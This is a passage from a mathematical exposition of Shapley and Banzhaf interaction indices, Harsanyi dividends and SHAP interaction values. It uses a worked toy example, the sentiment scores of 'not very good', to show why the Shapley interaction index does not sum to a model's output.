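The school then combines the marks with the Choquet integral, an averaging rule that starts from the lowest mark and adds each increase to the next mark, multiplied by the weight of the group of subjects with marks at least that high. Student A gets $10 + 6 \times 0.5 + 2 \times 0.45 = 13.9$ and student C gets 14.9, so the order reverses. The negative index for mathematics and physics means that they duplicate each other, and the positive indices for literature with each of them mean that it complements both. Literature also has the largest Shapley value, although it has the smallest weight on its own.

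When no group of three or more criteria has a dividend, the indices appear directly in the Choquet integral. For marks $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and Shapley values $\phi_i$, it equals

$$\sum_{I(ij)>0} I(ij)\min(x_i,x_j) + \sum_{I(ij)<0} |I(ij)|\max(x_i,x_j) + \sum_i x_i\Bigl(\phi_i - \tfrac12\sum_{j \neq i}|I(ij)|\Bigr).$$

In the formula that Grabisch and Roubens give in *Application of the Choquet Integral in Multicriteria Decision Making*, a positive index multiplies the lower of two marks, so a student needs both to be good. A negative index multiplies the higher mark, so one good mark is enough. If every mark is 1, the interaction terms cancel and only the sum of the Shapley values remains, so the interactions change how the criteria combine but not their total weight. Grabisch and Roubens describe the Shapley value as a true sharing of the total, and suggest that game theorists had no notion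 of interaction because it was not their core concern.

*A Coopetition Index for Coalitions in Simple Games* (2024) proposes indices that are positive if the players in a coalition prefer cooperation and negative if they prefer competition. Dividing such an index by the coalition's value gives a ratio between −1 and 1. These ratios can be compared between coalitions of any size, but they don't sum to a fixed total.

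### Linearity, dummy players and symmetry

Grabisch and Roubens start from an arbitrary rule $I$ that gives a number to every coalition in every game, and restrict it one axiom at a time. They assume $v(\varnothing) = 0$. To meet this assumption with a network, we can subtract the output on the fully masked input from every score, which leaves the discrete derivatives of all non-empty coalitions unchanged.

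Linearity comes first. Any game is a weighted sum of games that pay 1 to exactly one coalition and 0 to all others, so a linear index must be a weighted sum of the scores:

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} \alpha_T^S\, v(T).$$

For "not" and "good" this leaves seven free coefficients, one for each non-empty coalition of the three words.

The second axiom concerns dummy players, defined here as players $i$ who add the same amount, $v(i)$, possibly zero, to every coalition they join. The axiom requires that $I(i) = v(i)$ and that every larger coalition containing $i$ receive 0, because a player whose contribution never varies doesn't interact with anyone.

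Unanimity games turn this requirement into equations for the coefficients. Take the pair "not" and "good", and write $\alpha_T$ for the coefficient of $v(T)$. In the unanimity game on "very" and "good", "not" is a dummy, so the index of the pair must be 0. Only two coalitions score 1 in that game, which gives

$$\alpha_{\text{very, good}} + \alpha_{\text{not, very, good}} = 0.$$

In the unanimity game on "good" alone, "not" is again a dummy, and four coalitions score 1. The two coefficients above already cancel, so those of "good" and of "not, good" must cancel as well. The unanimity game on "very" gives the same result for "very" and "not, very". Adding "not" to a coalition therefore reverses the sign of its coefficient, and by the same argument so does adding "good". The seven coefficients reduce to two numbers, $p$ and $q$:

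$$I(\text{not, good}) = p\,[v(\text{not, good}) - v(\text{not}) - v(\text{good})] + q\,[v(\text{not, very, good}) - v(\text{not, very}) - v(\text{very, good}) + v(\text{very})].$$

The brackets are the discrete derivatives at the two possible contexts, −10 and −7. In general, linearity and the dummy axiom give

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} p_T^S\, \Delta_S v(T).$$

The alternating signs of the discrete derivative thus follow from the axioms. For a single player, the formula is a weighted sum of marginal contributions, so Grabisch and Roubens treat the "interaction" of one player as that player's value.

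Symmetry requires that renaming the players leave the index unchanged. The weight of a context can then depend only on the numbers of players in $S$, in $T$ and in the game, so we can write it as $p_t^s(n)$. With three words, the same two weights apply to all three pairs.

Many rules still satisfy all three axioms. Dividends do, and so does a rule that multiplies every pair's dividend by five, because the dummy axiom fixes the scale of the index only for single players. To single out one rule, a further axiom has to relate the index for groups to the index for single players.

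### The recursive axiom

Grabisch and Roubens find the connection by merging two players into one. Suppose "not" and "good" can appear only together, as a single player. The value of this merged player should equal the value of "not" in the game without "good", plus the value of "good" in the game without "not", plus the interaction between the two.

With Shapley values, the merged player is worth −6 alone and contributes −1 when "very" is present, an average of −3.5. In the game of "not" and "very", "not" has a value of −2. In the game of "very" and "good", "good" has a value of 7. The interaction must therefore be

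$$-3.5 - (-2) - 7 = -8.5.$$

There are two ways to extend this to larger groups, which Grabisch and Roubens prove equivalent under the first three axioms. The first subtracts the interactions of all smaller subsets from the value of the merged group. The second removes one player at a time. For every $j$ in $S$, the interaction of $S$ equals the interaction of the remaining members when $j$ is always present, minus their interaction when $j$ is absent.

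The second version also gives −8.5. When "not" is always present, "good" contributes −4 without "very" and 1 with it, so the Shapley value of "good" is −1.5. When "not" is absent, that value is 7, and $-1.5 - 7 = -8.5$. For all three words, the interaction of "not" and "good" is −7 with "very" always present and −10 without it, so the recursion gives $-7 - (-10) = 3$.

This axiom determines every remaining weight. In terms of discrete derivatives it reads

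$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} p_t^{s-1}(n-1)\,\bigl[\Delta_{S \setminus j} v(T \cup j) - \Delta_{S \setminus j} v(T)\bigr].$$

The bracket is $\Delta_S v(T)$, so $p_t^s(n) = p_t^{s-1}(n-1)$. Repeating the step until one player is left gives

$$p_t^s(n) = p_t^1(n-s+1).$$

The index for a group of $s$ players thus uses the weights for a single player in a game of $n - s + 1$ players, the number left after merging the group into one player. The values chosen for single players extend to groups in exactly one way.

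### The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices

The main theorem of the 1999 paper follows by inserting the weights of the two best-known values. The Shapley interaction index,

$$\mathrm{SII}(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \frac{t!\,(n-s-t)!}{(n-s+1)!}\, \Delta_S v(T),$$

is the only index that satisfies linearity, the dummy axiom, symmetry and the recursive axiom and equals the Shapley value for single players. The Banzhaf interaction index, which Roubens had proposed in 1996,

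$$\mathrm{BII}(S) = \frac{1}{2^{n-s}} \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \Delta_S v(T),$$

is the only one that satisfies the same axioms and equals the Banzhaf value for single players.

In the three-word game each pair has two contexts, and both formulas weight them equally. The joint effect of "not" and "very" is 0 without "good" and 3 with it, so their index is 1.5. The index is −8.5 for "not" and "good", 3.5 for "very" and "good", and 3 for the whole phrase.

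The SII and the Banzhaf index of a pair can differ once there are at least four features. Grabisch and colleagues describe the weights as probabilities. The SII draws the size of the context first, with every size equally likely, and then draws a context of that size at random. The Banzhaf index makes every context equally likely, so most of its weight falls on medium-sized contexts, which are the most numerous. With 20 features, contexts are drawn from the 18 features outside the pair. The Banzhaf index puts 76 per cent of its weight on contexts of 7 to 11 features, compared with 26 per cent for the SII. The empty context has a weight of 1/19 in the SII and 1/262,144 in the Banzhaf index. In a network, the Banzhaf index therefore mostly measures joint effects with about half the input masked, while the SII also gives substantial weight to nearly empty and nearly complete inputs.

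The SII averages over contexts, which reduces the effect of noise. If the scores have independent errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the dividend of a pair has standard deviation $2\sigma$. For the SII of a pair, it is $1.4\sigma$ with three features and about $0.15\sigma$ with twenty, if the analyst evaluates every context.

The SII also hides variation in a joint effect. Suppose the network had scored "not very good" at 16 instead of −1. The joint effect of "not" and "good" would still be −10 without "very" but +10 with it, so their SII would be 0. Fujimoto and colleagues caution that a zero index means only that the members of a group have no simultaneous interaction on average, and that they may still interact.

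The theorem doesn't determine which of the two values to start from. The Shapley value satisfies the efficiency axiom, while the Banzhaf value satisfies 2-efficiency, which requires that the values of two players add up to the value of the player formed by merging them. "Not" and "good" have Banzhaf values of −6.25 and 2.75, which sum to −3.5, the value of the merged player. Their Shapley values sum to −3, which doesn't match. An analyst who joins two tokens into one feature therefore leaves their combined Banzhaf value unchanged but may change their combined Shapley value.

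Grabisch and Roubens also extend 2-efficiency to groups. If $i$ and $j$ merge, the index of any group containing the merged player must equal the sum of two indices, one for the group with $i$ in the merged player's place and one for the group with $j$ there. This condition can replace the recursive axiom in the characterisation of the Banzhaf interaction index, provided the index of the full set $N$ equals its discrete derivative.

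### The formulas in terms of dividends

Both indices become simpler in terms of dividends:

$$\mathrm{SII}(S) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{a(T)}{t-s+1}, \qquad \mathrm{BII}(S) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{a(T)}{2^{t-s}}.$$

The first denominator comes from merging $S$ into one player and letting this player and all the others arrive in random order. The players who arrive before $S$ form its context, and a short count shows that each context occurs with probability equal to its SII weight. The dividend $a(T)$ enters the discrete derivative only if the other $t - s$ members of $T$ are already present, so the merged player must arrive after them. This has probability $1/(t-s+1)$, because each of these $t - s + 1$ players is equally likely to arrive last. For the Banzhaf index, each outside player is present independently with probability ½, so the other $t - s$ members of $T$ are all present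 with probability $1/2^{t-s}$.

For the pair "not" and "good" the first formula gives

$$\mathrm{SII}(\text{not, good}) = -10 + \tfrac{3}{2} = -8.5.$$

The pair "not" and "very" has a dividend of 0, and its SII of 1.5 comes entirely from the dividend of the full phrase. An SII therefore cannot show whether a pair has a joint effect of its own or only takes part in a larger one.

All the SII terms together still determine the game. Grabisch and colleagues recover the dividends with the formula

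$$a(S) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} B_{t-s}\, \mathrm{SII}(T),$$

where $B_0 = 1$, $B_1 = -\tfrac12$, $B_2 = \tfrac16$ and so on are the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in formulas for sums of powers. For "not" and "good" the formula gives $-8.5 - \tfrac12 \times 3 = -10$. For "not" alone it gives $-6 - \tfrac12(1.5 - 8.5) + \tfrac16 \times 3 = -2$.

### The multilinear extension

Owen's 1972 paper supplies a geometric picture. If we let each variable in the dividend polynomial take any value between 0 and 1, the polynomial becomes the multilinear extension of the game:

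$$g(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} a(S) \prod_{i \in S} x_i.$$

Each coalition is a corner of an $n$-dimensional cube, and $g$ at that corner is the coalition's score. At a point $x$ inside the cube, $g(x)$ is the expected score when each feature $i$ is independently present with probability $x_i$.

Differentiating $g$ with respect to every variable in $S$ gives the expected joint effect of $S$. The Shapley interaction index is the integral of this derivative along the cube's main diagonal, from the corner where all features are absent to the corner where all are present:

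$$\mathrm{SII}(S) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial^s g}{\prod_{i \in S} \partial x_i}(\lambda, \dots, \lambda)\, d\lambda.$$

The Banzhaf interaction index is the same derivative at the centre of the cube, where every $\lambda$ is ½. Owen proved this for single players in *Multilinear extensions and the Banzhaf value* (1975) and used it to approximate voting power in the US electoral college.

For "good", the derivative along the diagonal is

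$$6 - 10\lambda + 2\lambda + 3\lambda^2 = 6 - 8\lambda + 3\lambda^2.$$

Its integral from 0 to 1 is 3, the Shapley value, and its value at ½ is 2.75, the Banzhaf value. At 0 it is 6, the dividend of "good". At 1 it is 1, which is what "good" adds when both other words are present.

For "not" and "good", the derivative is $-10 + 3\lambda$. Because it is linear in $\lambda$, its average over the diagonal equals its value at the centre, so the SII and the Banzhaf index agree on the pairs in this example.

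### The wider family

Fujimoto and colleagues show that every cardinal-probabilistic index corresponds to a way of averaging the derivative along this diagonal. For each group size there is exactly one probability distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 that reproduces the index's weights. In terms of dividends, each index is a sum over the coalitions $T$ that contain $S$, and the distribution determines how much of each $a(T)$ it includes:

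| Index | Coefficient of $a(T)$ | Point or distribution on the diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | $1/(t-s+1)$ | uniform from 0 to 1 |
| Banzhaf | $1/2^{t-s}$ | ½ |
| Chaining | $s/t$ | density $s\lambda^{s-1}$ |
| Möbius (dividends) | 1 if $T = S$, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Co-Möbius | 1 | 1 |

The five indices give the following numbers for the phrase:

| Coalition | Shapley | Banzhaf | Chaining | Möbius | Co-Möbius |
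|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | −6 | −6.25 | −6 | −2 | −9 |
| very | 2 | 1.75 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| good | 3 | 2.75 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| not, very | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| not, good | −8.5 | −8.5 | −8 | −10 | −7 |
| very, good | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| not, very, good | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

They agree on the whole phrase because no other words are left to form a context. On smaller coalitions, they differ only in how much of larger coalitions' joint effects they include.

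The chaining index, which Marichal and Roubens introduced, also equals the Shapley value for single players. Players arrive one at a time in random order, and the index is the average joint effect of $S$ when its last member arrives, with all the outside players already there as the context. "Not" and "good" are both present before "very" in two of the six orders, so their chaining index is $\tfrac13(-10) + \tfrac23(-7) = -8$. The chaining index gives larger contexts more weight than the SII does, because in the SII the whole group arrives at once, while waiting for the last member gives outsiders more time to arrive. The coefficient $s/t$ is the probability that the last member of $T$ to arrive belongs to $S$.

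The chaining index satisfies linearity, the dummy axiom and symmetry, so these three axioms and the Shapley value for single players do not uniquely determine the SII. The recursive axiom must be the one that excludes the chaining index.

### Partnerships instead of recursion

Fujimoto and colleagues consider the recursive axiom "rather technical" and tailor-made for the result, and they replace it with one that uses partnerships. A partnership is a group whose members have no effect on any outside coalition until all of them are present. For example, if a tokenizer splits the word "good" into two pieces and the network responds to them only when it has both, the pieces are a partnership and act as one player.

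The partnership idea first helps to characterise the whole family. A partnership is a dummy if it adds the same amount to every outside coalition. The dummy partnership axiom requires that its index equal this amount and that any larger group containing it receive 0. Every coalition $S$ is a dummy partnership in its own unanimity game, where its joint effect is 1 in every context, so the weights on the contexts must sum to 1. This fixes the scale for groups, which the original dummy axiom left open.

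A second condition makes the weights non-negative. If the joint effects of all groups of 2 to $k$ players are non-negative in every context, the index of those groups must be non-negative too. Together with additivity, symmetry and the corresponding condition for single players, these axioms characterise the cardinal-probabilistic indices.

Fujimoto and colleagues single out the SII by adding the efficiency axiom and reduced-partnership consistency, which requires the index of a partnership to equal the value of a single player who replaces it. For example, if the word "good" consists of two pieces, their SII is 3, which is the Shapley value of the whole word in the three-word game.

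We can use unanimity games to check that no other index in the family satisfies the axioms. In the unanimity game on $T$, any subset $S$ of $T$ is a partnership, because the game pays nothing until all of $T$ is present. Replacing $S$ with one player leaves $t - s + 1$ players who matter, and efficiency and symmetry give each of them $1/(t-s+1)$. By consistency, this is also the index of $S$. If $S$ has a member outside $T$, that member is a dummy who adds nothing, so the index is 0. Linearity extends these values to all games and gives the dividend formula for the SII.

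Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, under linearity, symmetry and the dummy partnership axiom, this consistency condition is equivalent to the recursive axiom. The consistency condition is easier to judge because it describes a situation that can arise in the data. If an analyst wants two tokens that work only as a unit to have the same index as the unit, the SII is the right extension of the Shapley value.

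The chaining index follows from the partnership-allocation axiom, which requires the index of a partnership to be a multiple of any one member's value, with the multiple depending only on the number of members. In the unanimity game on $S$, each member has a value of $1/s$ and the group has an index of 1, so the multiple is $s$. In the unanimity game on a larger set $T$, each member has a value of $1/t$, so the group's index is $s/t$. For the two pieces of "good", the chaining index is about 2.17, twice the Shapley value of one piece in a game of four players. The chaining index therefore changes when a tokenizer splits a word, even if the network treats the split and unsplit versions alike.

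The efficiency axiom in both the 1999 axioms and the later version applies only to single players, and neither set of axioms constrains the sum over all groups. In the three-word example, the values of "not", "very" and "good" already sum to the full −1 before the SII of the pairs and of the whole phrase is added.

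## Why the Shapley interaction index does not sum to the output

The single-feature terms of the Shapley interaction index (SII) are the Shapley values, which already sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. As Tsai and colleagues point out, the index can therefore satisfy interaction efficiency only if the terms for pairs and larger groups sum to zero, and in general they don't.

A two-word phrase is enough to show that the Shapley interaction index (SII) does not sum to the output. In "very good", "very" alone scores 0, "good" alone scores 6 and both together score 8. Their Shapley values are 1 and 7, which already sum to 8. Because the phrase has no other words, the SII of the pair is its joint effect, 8 − 0 − 6 = 2, and the three terms sum to 10. The total differs from the output whenever the two words interact.

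For "not very good", the output to explain is −1:

| Terms included | Sum of the SII |
|---|---|
| single words | −6 + 2 + 3 = −1 |
| single words and pairs | −1 + 1.5 − 8.5 + 3.5 = −4.5 |
| all coalitions | −4.5 + 3 = −1.5 |

The last term brings the total closer to −1 only because the three-word effect is positive and the pairs sum to a negative number.

Averaging over contexts differently would not help. Any index that gives single features their Shapley values, and gives 0 to every coalition containing a feature with no effect, must either give 0 to a pure interaction between two features or have the wrong total. In the unanimity game on $i$ and $j$, the two features get ½ each, which already adds up to the full payoff of 1. Interaction efficiency would then force the pair's term to be 0, even though the game consists only of an interaction between $i$ and $j$.

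### How often the index counts each dividend

The size of the error follows from the dividend formula for the SII, in which a coalition $S$ of $s$ features receives $a(T)/(t-s+1)$ from every coalition $T$ that contains it. A coalition $T$ of $t$ features has $\binom{t}{s}$ subsets of size $s$. All the terms of size $s$ together therefore count the dividend $a(T)$

$$\binom{t}{s}\frac{1}{t-s+1} = \frac{1}{t+1}\binom{t+1}{s}$$

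times. For $s = 1$ this is 1, because the Shapley values distribute every dividend exactly once. For $s = 2$ it is $t/2$.

To get the count over all coalitions, add these numbers for $s = 1$ to $t$. The binomial coefficients $\binom{t+1}{s}$ sum to $2^{t+1}$ when $s$ runs from 0 to $t+1$. The first and the last, which are both 1, are missing from our sum, so the count is

$$\frac{2^{t+1} - 2}{t+1}.$$

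If the explanation stops at pairs, the count is $1 + t/2$ for a coalition of two or more features.

| Features in $T$ | Count with single features and pairs | Count with all coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 6 | 186 |

In the phrase, the single-word dividends sum to 4, the pair dividends sum to −8, and the three-word dividend is 3, so the output is $4 - 8 + 3 = -1$. The SII total is $4 - 2 \times 8 + 3.5 \times 3 = -1.5$, and without the three-word term it is $4 - 2 \times 8 + 2.5 \times 3 = -4.5$, as in the first table.

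Dividing every term by the same constant does not make the terms sum to the output, because the number of times an interaction is counted depends on its size. A network that computes a pure interaction of two features and one that computes a pure interaction of four can both have an output of 1, but their SII totals are 2 and 6. The total does equal the output for an additive game, in which each feature contributes a fixed amount, because the terms for groups of two or more features are then zero, as Grabisch and Roubens show.

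### What the pair terms sum to

Owen's multilinear extension shows what the pair terms add up to instead. Let $h(\lambda)$ be its value on the main diagonal, where each feature is present with probability $\lambda$, so $h(0) = v(\varnothing)$ and $h(1) = v(N)$.

The SII integrates the extension's derivatives along this diagonal. The derivatives for all single features add up to $h'(\lambda)$, so

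$$\sum_{i} \mathrm{SII}(i) = \int_0^1 h'(\lambda)\, d\lambda = h(1) - h(0) = v(N) - v(\varnothing).$$

This is efficiency for values. The second derivative $h''(\lambda)$ contains the mixed derivative of each pair twice, once for each order of the two features. For pairs, the same calculation therefore gives

$$\sum_{\{i,j\}} \mathrm{SII}(ij) = \frac12 \int_0^1 h''(\lambda)\, d\lambda = \frac12\,\bigl[h'(1) - h'(0)\bigr].$$

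At $\lambda = 1$, the slope $h'$ is the sum of what each feature adds when all the others are present. At $\lambda = 0$, it is the sum of what each feature adds on its own. Written out in scores, the pair total is

$$\frac12 \sum_{i} \Bigl( \bigl[v(N) - v(N \setminus i)\bigr] - \bigl[v(i) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] \Bigr).$$

When the other two words are present, "not", "very" and "good" add −9, 5 and 1 to the output, a total of −3. On their own they add −2, 0 and 6, a total of 4. The three pair terms sum to half the difference, (−3 − 4)/2 = −3.5.

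The pair total thus compares what the features contribute when added last with what they contribute when added first. It is positive if the features mostly complement each other and negative if they mostly duplicate or counteract each other. It isn't a portion of the output. If "good" added 10 more points in every context, the output would rise by 10 and the pair total would stay at −3.5.

Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP-IQ*, prove a related result for groups of any size. In the sum of all the SII terms for groups of $s$ features, the scores of coalitions with at least $s$ and at most $n - s$ features cancel out. With 20 features, for example, each of the 190 pair terms depends on all 1,048,576 scores, but their sum depends on only 42: the scores of the empty coalition, the full coalition, the 20 single features and the 20 coalitions that lack one feature. If an estimate's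 only errors are in the scores of coalitions with 2 to 18 features, its pair total is therefore exactly right, even though its individual terms may be far off.

### Only the dividends sum correctly over all coalitions

The SII shares its problem with almost every other cardinal-probabilistic index. This follows from the coefficients that Fujimoto and colleagues publish for the family. Each index in it has the form

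$$I(S) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} q_t^s\, a(T),$$

where $q_t^s$ is the total weight that the index puts on those contexts of $S$ that contain the rest of $T$. It cannot be negative, because the weights are not. If $T = S$, there is no rest, every context qualifies, and $q_s^s = 1$. Every coalition thus receives its own dividend in full, plus a non-negative share of each larger dividend.

Now add the terms of all non-empty coalitions and collect what multiplies each dividend:

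$$\sum_{S \neq \varnothing} I(S) = \sum_{T \neq \varnothing} a(T) \left[ 1 + \sum_{s=1}^{t-1} \binom{t}{s}\, q_t^s \right].$$

Interaction efficiency requires this to equal the plain sum of the dividends for every game, including the unanimity game on $T$, where $a(T) = 1$ is the only nonzero dividend. The bracket must then be 1 and the inner sum 0. The terms of the inner sum are non-negative, so each must be 0, and no coalition can receive a share of a larger coalition's dividend. That leaves $I(S) = a(S)$, the Möbius transform. The dividends do have the right total, so they are the only cardinal-probabilistic index that satisfies interaction efficiency at explanation order $n$.

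The other indices differ in how much they overcount. In the unanimity game on three features, where the output is 1, the five indices give these totals for each size:

| Index | Single features | Pairs | All three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Banzhaf | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1 | 3.25 |
| Shapley | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Chaining | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Co-Möbius | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

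The gap grows quickly with the number of interacting features. For a pure interaction of $t$ features, the Banzhaf total is $(3^t - 1)/2^t$, the chaining total is $2^{t-1}$ and the co-Möbius total is $2^t - 1$. For ten features, these totals are about 58, 512 and 1,023, compared with 186 for the SII.

In a game with dividends of both signs, the overcounted amounts partly offset each other, so the total can take any value. For "not very good", the Banzhaf total is −2.25, the chaining total is 0 and the co-Möbius total is 1. The chaining total is 0 even though the chaining index counts a three-way interaction more often than the SII does. That total would suggest a neutral score for a phrase that the network scores as negative.

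The proof requires the weights to be non-negative. Suppose an index averages each word's marginal contributions with a weight of ½ on the empty context, ½ on each context of one word and −½ on the context of two words. These weights still sum to 1. "Not", "very" and "good" get −3.5, −1.5 and 4.5, and if we keep the SII terms for the pairs and for the whole phrase, the terms sum to the correct total, −1. But the negative term for "very" is misleading, because adding "very" does not lower the score in any context.

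The proof also assumes that every coalition has a term. If the explanation stops at order $k$, coalitions with more than $k$ members have no term, and an index has to distribute their dividends among smaller coalitions for the terms to sum to the output. Other rules are then possible, including the Shapley-Taylor index and Faith-Shap.

### What the dividends give up

The two papers that introduce these rules trace the failure to the recursive axiom, which ties the index of a group to the indices of smaller groups. Dhamdhere and colleagues say their main axiomatic contribution is replacing this axiom with interaction efficiency. Tsai and colleagues argue that the recursive axiom makes the index unique, potentially at the expense of other desirable properties.

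The dividends show that the recursive axiom and interaction efficiency are compatible, at least when every coalition has a term. Dividends satisfy linearity, the dummy axiom and symmetry, as noted earlier, and they satisfy the recursive axiom too. For any feature $j$ in $S$,

$$\Delta_S v(\varnothing) = \Delta_{S \setminus j}\, v(j) - \Delta_{S \setminus j}\, v(\varnothing).$$

The first term on the right is the dividend of the other members in the game where $j$ is always present, and the second is their dividend in the game where $j$ is absent.

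The SII and the dividends satisfy the same four axioms but start the recursion from different values for single features. The recursive axiom produces the SII if each feature starts with its Shapley value, and the dividends if each starts with what it adds to the empty coalition. Requiring Shapley values for single features causes the conflict with interaction efficiency, as the unanimity game on two features showed.

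The dividends do not satisfy efficiency for values. The single words get −2, 0 and 6, which sum to 4 instead of −1. "Very" gets 0 although it raises the score by 5 when the other two words are present, because its whole effect is counted in the terms for larger groups. A reader who looks only at the single-word terms would conclude that "very" doesn't matter and that the phrase is positive. Dividends therefore have to be read as a complete list, while the single-word terms of the SII can stand alone as an explanation.

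### Amplified totals and unexpected signs

Dhamdhere and colleagues use two small models to argue that the missing sum makes the SII hard to interpret. The first adds a three-way interaction of strength $c$ to three individual effects:

$$F = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + c\,x_1x_2x_3,$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 otherwise. In an explanation that stops at pairs, they would expect individual effects of 1 each and an interaction effect of $c$, split equally among the three pairs. The SII gives each pair $c/2$ instead of $c/3$, so the interaction terms total $3c/2$.

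They then try to restore the overall total by subtracting half of each pair's SII from the Shapley values of its two members. Each Shapley value is $1 + c/3$, and each feature belongs to two pairs, so this leaves an individual effect of

$$1 + \frac{c}{3} - \frac{c}{2} = 1 - \frac{c}{6}.$$

The paper gives the individual effect as $1 - c/3$, which appears to be a slip. The conclusion still holds, but the effect turns negative once $c$ exceeds 6 instead of 3. At $c = 12$ the effect is −1, although each feature adds at least 1 in every context.

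The amplification grows with the size of the interaction. If the output is a product of $n$ features, and equals 1 when all of them are present, every pair has an SII of $1/(n-1)$. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the pair terms total $n/2$. With 20 features, the pair terms sum to 10, but the output is only 1.

"Amplification" fairly describes the sum but not the individual terms. No coalition receives more than the full amount of any dividend, and in the first model each pair gets only half of $c$. The pair total becomes too large because all three pairs include the same interaction. The total is not always too large, because when dividends have opposite signs, the pair terms can shrink or vanish, as they do in the second model.

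That model is a majority vote, which returns 1 if at least half of the features are present and 0 otherwise. Its output depends entirely on features acting together, but with three or more features the SII of every pair is 0, a result Dhamdhere and colleagues call unexpected.

The pair's SII is zero because its joint effect is +1 at one context size and −1 at another, and the SII gives every context size the same total weight. Suppose a majority needs $m$ features. If $m - 2$ others are present, the pair reaches the majority only by joining together, so its joint effect is +1. If $m - 1$ others are present, either member is enough and the second adds nothing, so the joint effect is −1. In all other contexts the joint effect is 0.

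With three features, the Shapley values are ⅓ each and the pairwise terms are 0, so together they sum to the correct total of 1. A correct total is therefore no evidence that the terms have captured the interactions.

The term for all three features is −2, which Dhamdhere and colleagues also find unintuitive. As the number of features grows, the output stays at 1, but the sum of all SII terms grows in size and keeps changing sign. For three to seven features, the sums are −1, 2, 7, −8 and −33. With four features, the term is −0.5 for each group of three and 3 for the full group, which contradicts Dhamdhere and colleagues' statement that all the terms for groups have the same sign for any given number of features.

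Only part of this behaviour is due to the missing sum. Every cardinal-probabilistic index gives the full set its dividend, so the −2 is also a dividend, and it has a simple explanation. Each of the three pairs reaches a majority by itself and has a dividend of 1, which makes 3, and the last term has to bring the total back down to 1. With more features, the dividends grow and alternate in sign too. For seven features, the sums for each group size are:

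| Group size | Dividends | SII |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 35 | 0 |
| 5 | −84 | −14 |
| 6 | 70 | 0 |
| 7 | −20 | −20 |
| Total | 1 | −33 |

The dividends have the right total, but they involve much larger numbers than the SII, because interaction efficiency fixes the sum of the terms without limiting their size. This weakens an argument by Tsai and colleagues, who cite the majority example to show that terms can become unintuitive when an index doesn't have to distribute a fixed amount. The dividends distribute a fixed amount here, yet few readers would find 35, −84, 70 and −20 an intuitive account of a vote.

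### A measure of synergy

Grabisch and Roubens wanted an index that measures whether players gain by cooperating, on average over the coalitions they might join, because you cannot tell from a player's Shapley value why that value is large or small. They write that the interaction of a single player has no intuitive meaning, and include single players only so that the index covers every coalition. On this view, adding a player's value to a pair's interaction mixes two different quantities.

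Gevaert and Saeys defend the index on similar grounds. In game theory the players share the proceeds, and the Shapley values already divide all of them, so it would make no sense to pay $i$ and $j$ individually and then pay the pair again. The interaction terms are additional information about which players work well or badly together.

The amplified terms correctly measure average joint effects across contexts, rather than shares of the output. In the model with the three-way interaction, a pair has no joint effect without the third feature and a joint effect of $c$ with it, so the average is $c/2$. In the product of 20 features, a pair has a joint effect of 1 when the other 18 are all present and 0 in every other context. The SII gives that one context a weight of 1/19, so each pair's index is 1/19. All 190 pairs get this value from the same 20-way interaction, so adding their indices counts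 that interaction repeatedly and gives a total of 10.

But explanations of networks often have a different purpose. Gevaert and Saeys accept that in machine learning it makes sense to assign part of a function's behaviour to a group of inputs, separately from the effects of its members. Fumagalli and colleagues likewise call efficiency a desirable property in this setting. It is also tempting to read the SII as a breakdown of the output because every term is in log-odds, as the output is.

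For "not very good", the SII of "not" and "good" is −8.5, which means that the Shapley value of "good" is 8.5 lower when "not" is always present than when it is absent. An analyst can use this number to check that the network responds to negation, or to compare the pair with "very" and "good", whose SII is 3.5. But "not" and "good" do not jointly account for −8.5 of the phrase's output of −1, because each word's Shapley value already includes half of the pair's dividend.

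## Adjusting the Shapley interaction index so that it sums to the output

The earliest adjustment in machine learning keeps the pair terms of the Shapley interaction index (SII) and subtracts them from the Shapley values, which already include a share of every joint effect. Including larger groups requires further corrections. When every group has a term, the corrected SII values equal the Harsanyi dividends.

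### SHAP interaction values

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, introduced the repair for models that combine many decision trees. They use the name SHAP values for Shapley values of a game in which $v(S)$ is the model's expected output given the features in $S$. Their explanation is a matrix with one row and one column per feature. Each pair's SII goes in equal halves to its two entries, and the diagonal takes what is left of the feature's Shapley value:

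$$M_{ij} = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{SII}(ij), \qquad M_{ii} = \phi_i - \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}.$$

For "not very good" this gives:

| | not | very | good | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | −2.5 | 0.75 | −4.25 | −6 |
| very | 0.75 | −0.5 | 1.75 | 2 |
| good | −4.25 | 1.75 | 5.5 | 3 |

Each row sums to a Shapley value by construction, so the whole matrix sums to −1. The diagonal entries, which Lundberg and colleagues call main effects, sum to 2.5, and the three pairs sum to −3.5. Dhamdhere and colleagues made the same subtraction in their model with a three-way interaction.

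The matrix is useful when a feature's Shapley value varies between inputs for no visible reason. Lundberg and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths among 9,932 people in a US health study, whom researchers followed for up to 20 years. People with the same blood pressure had noticeably different SHAP values for it. The main effect of blood pressure varied much less, and its interaction with age accounted for most of the difference. High blood pressure raised the predicted risk more for younger people.

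### Corrections for larger groups

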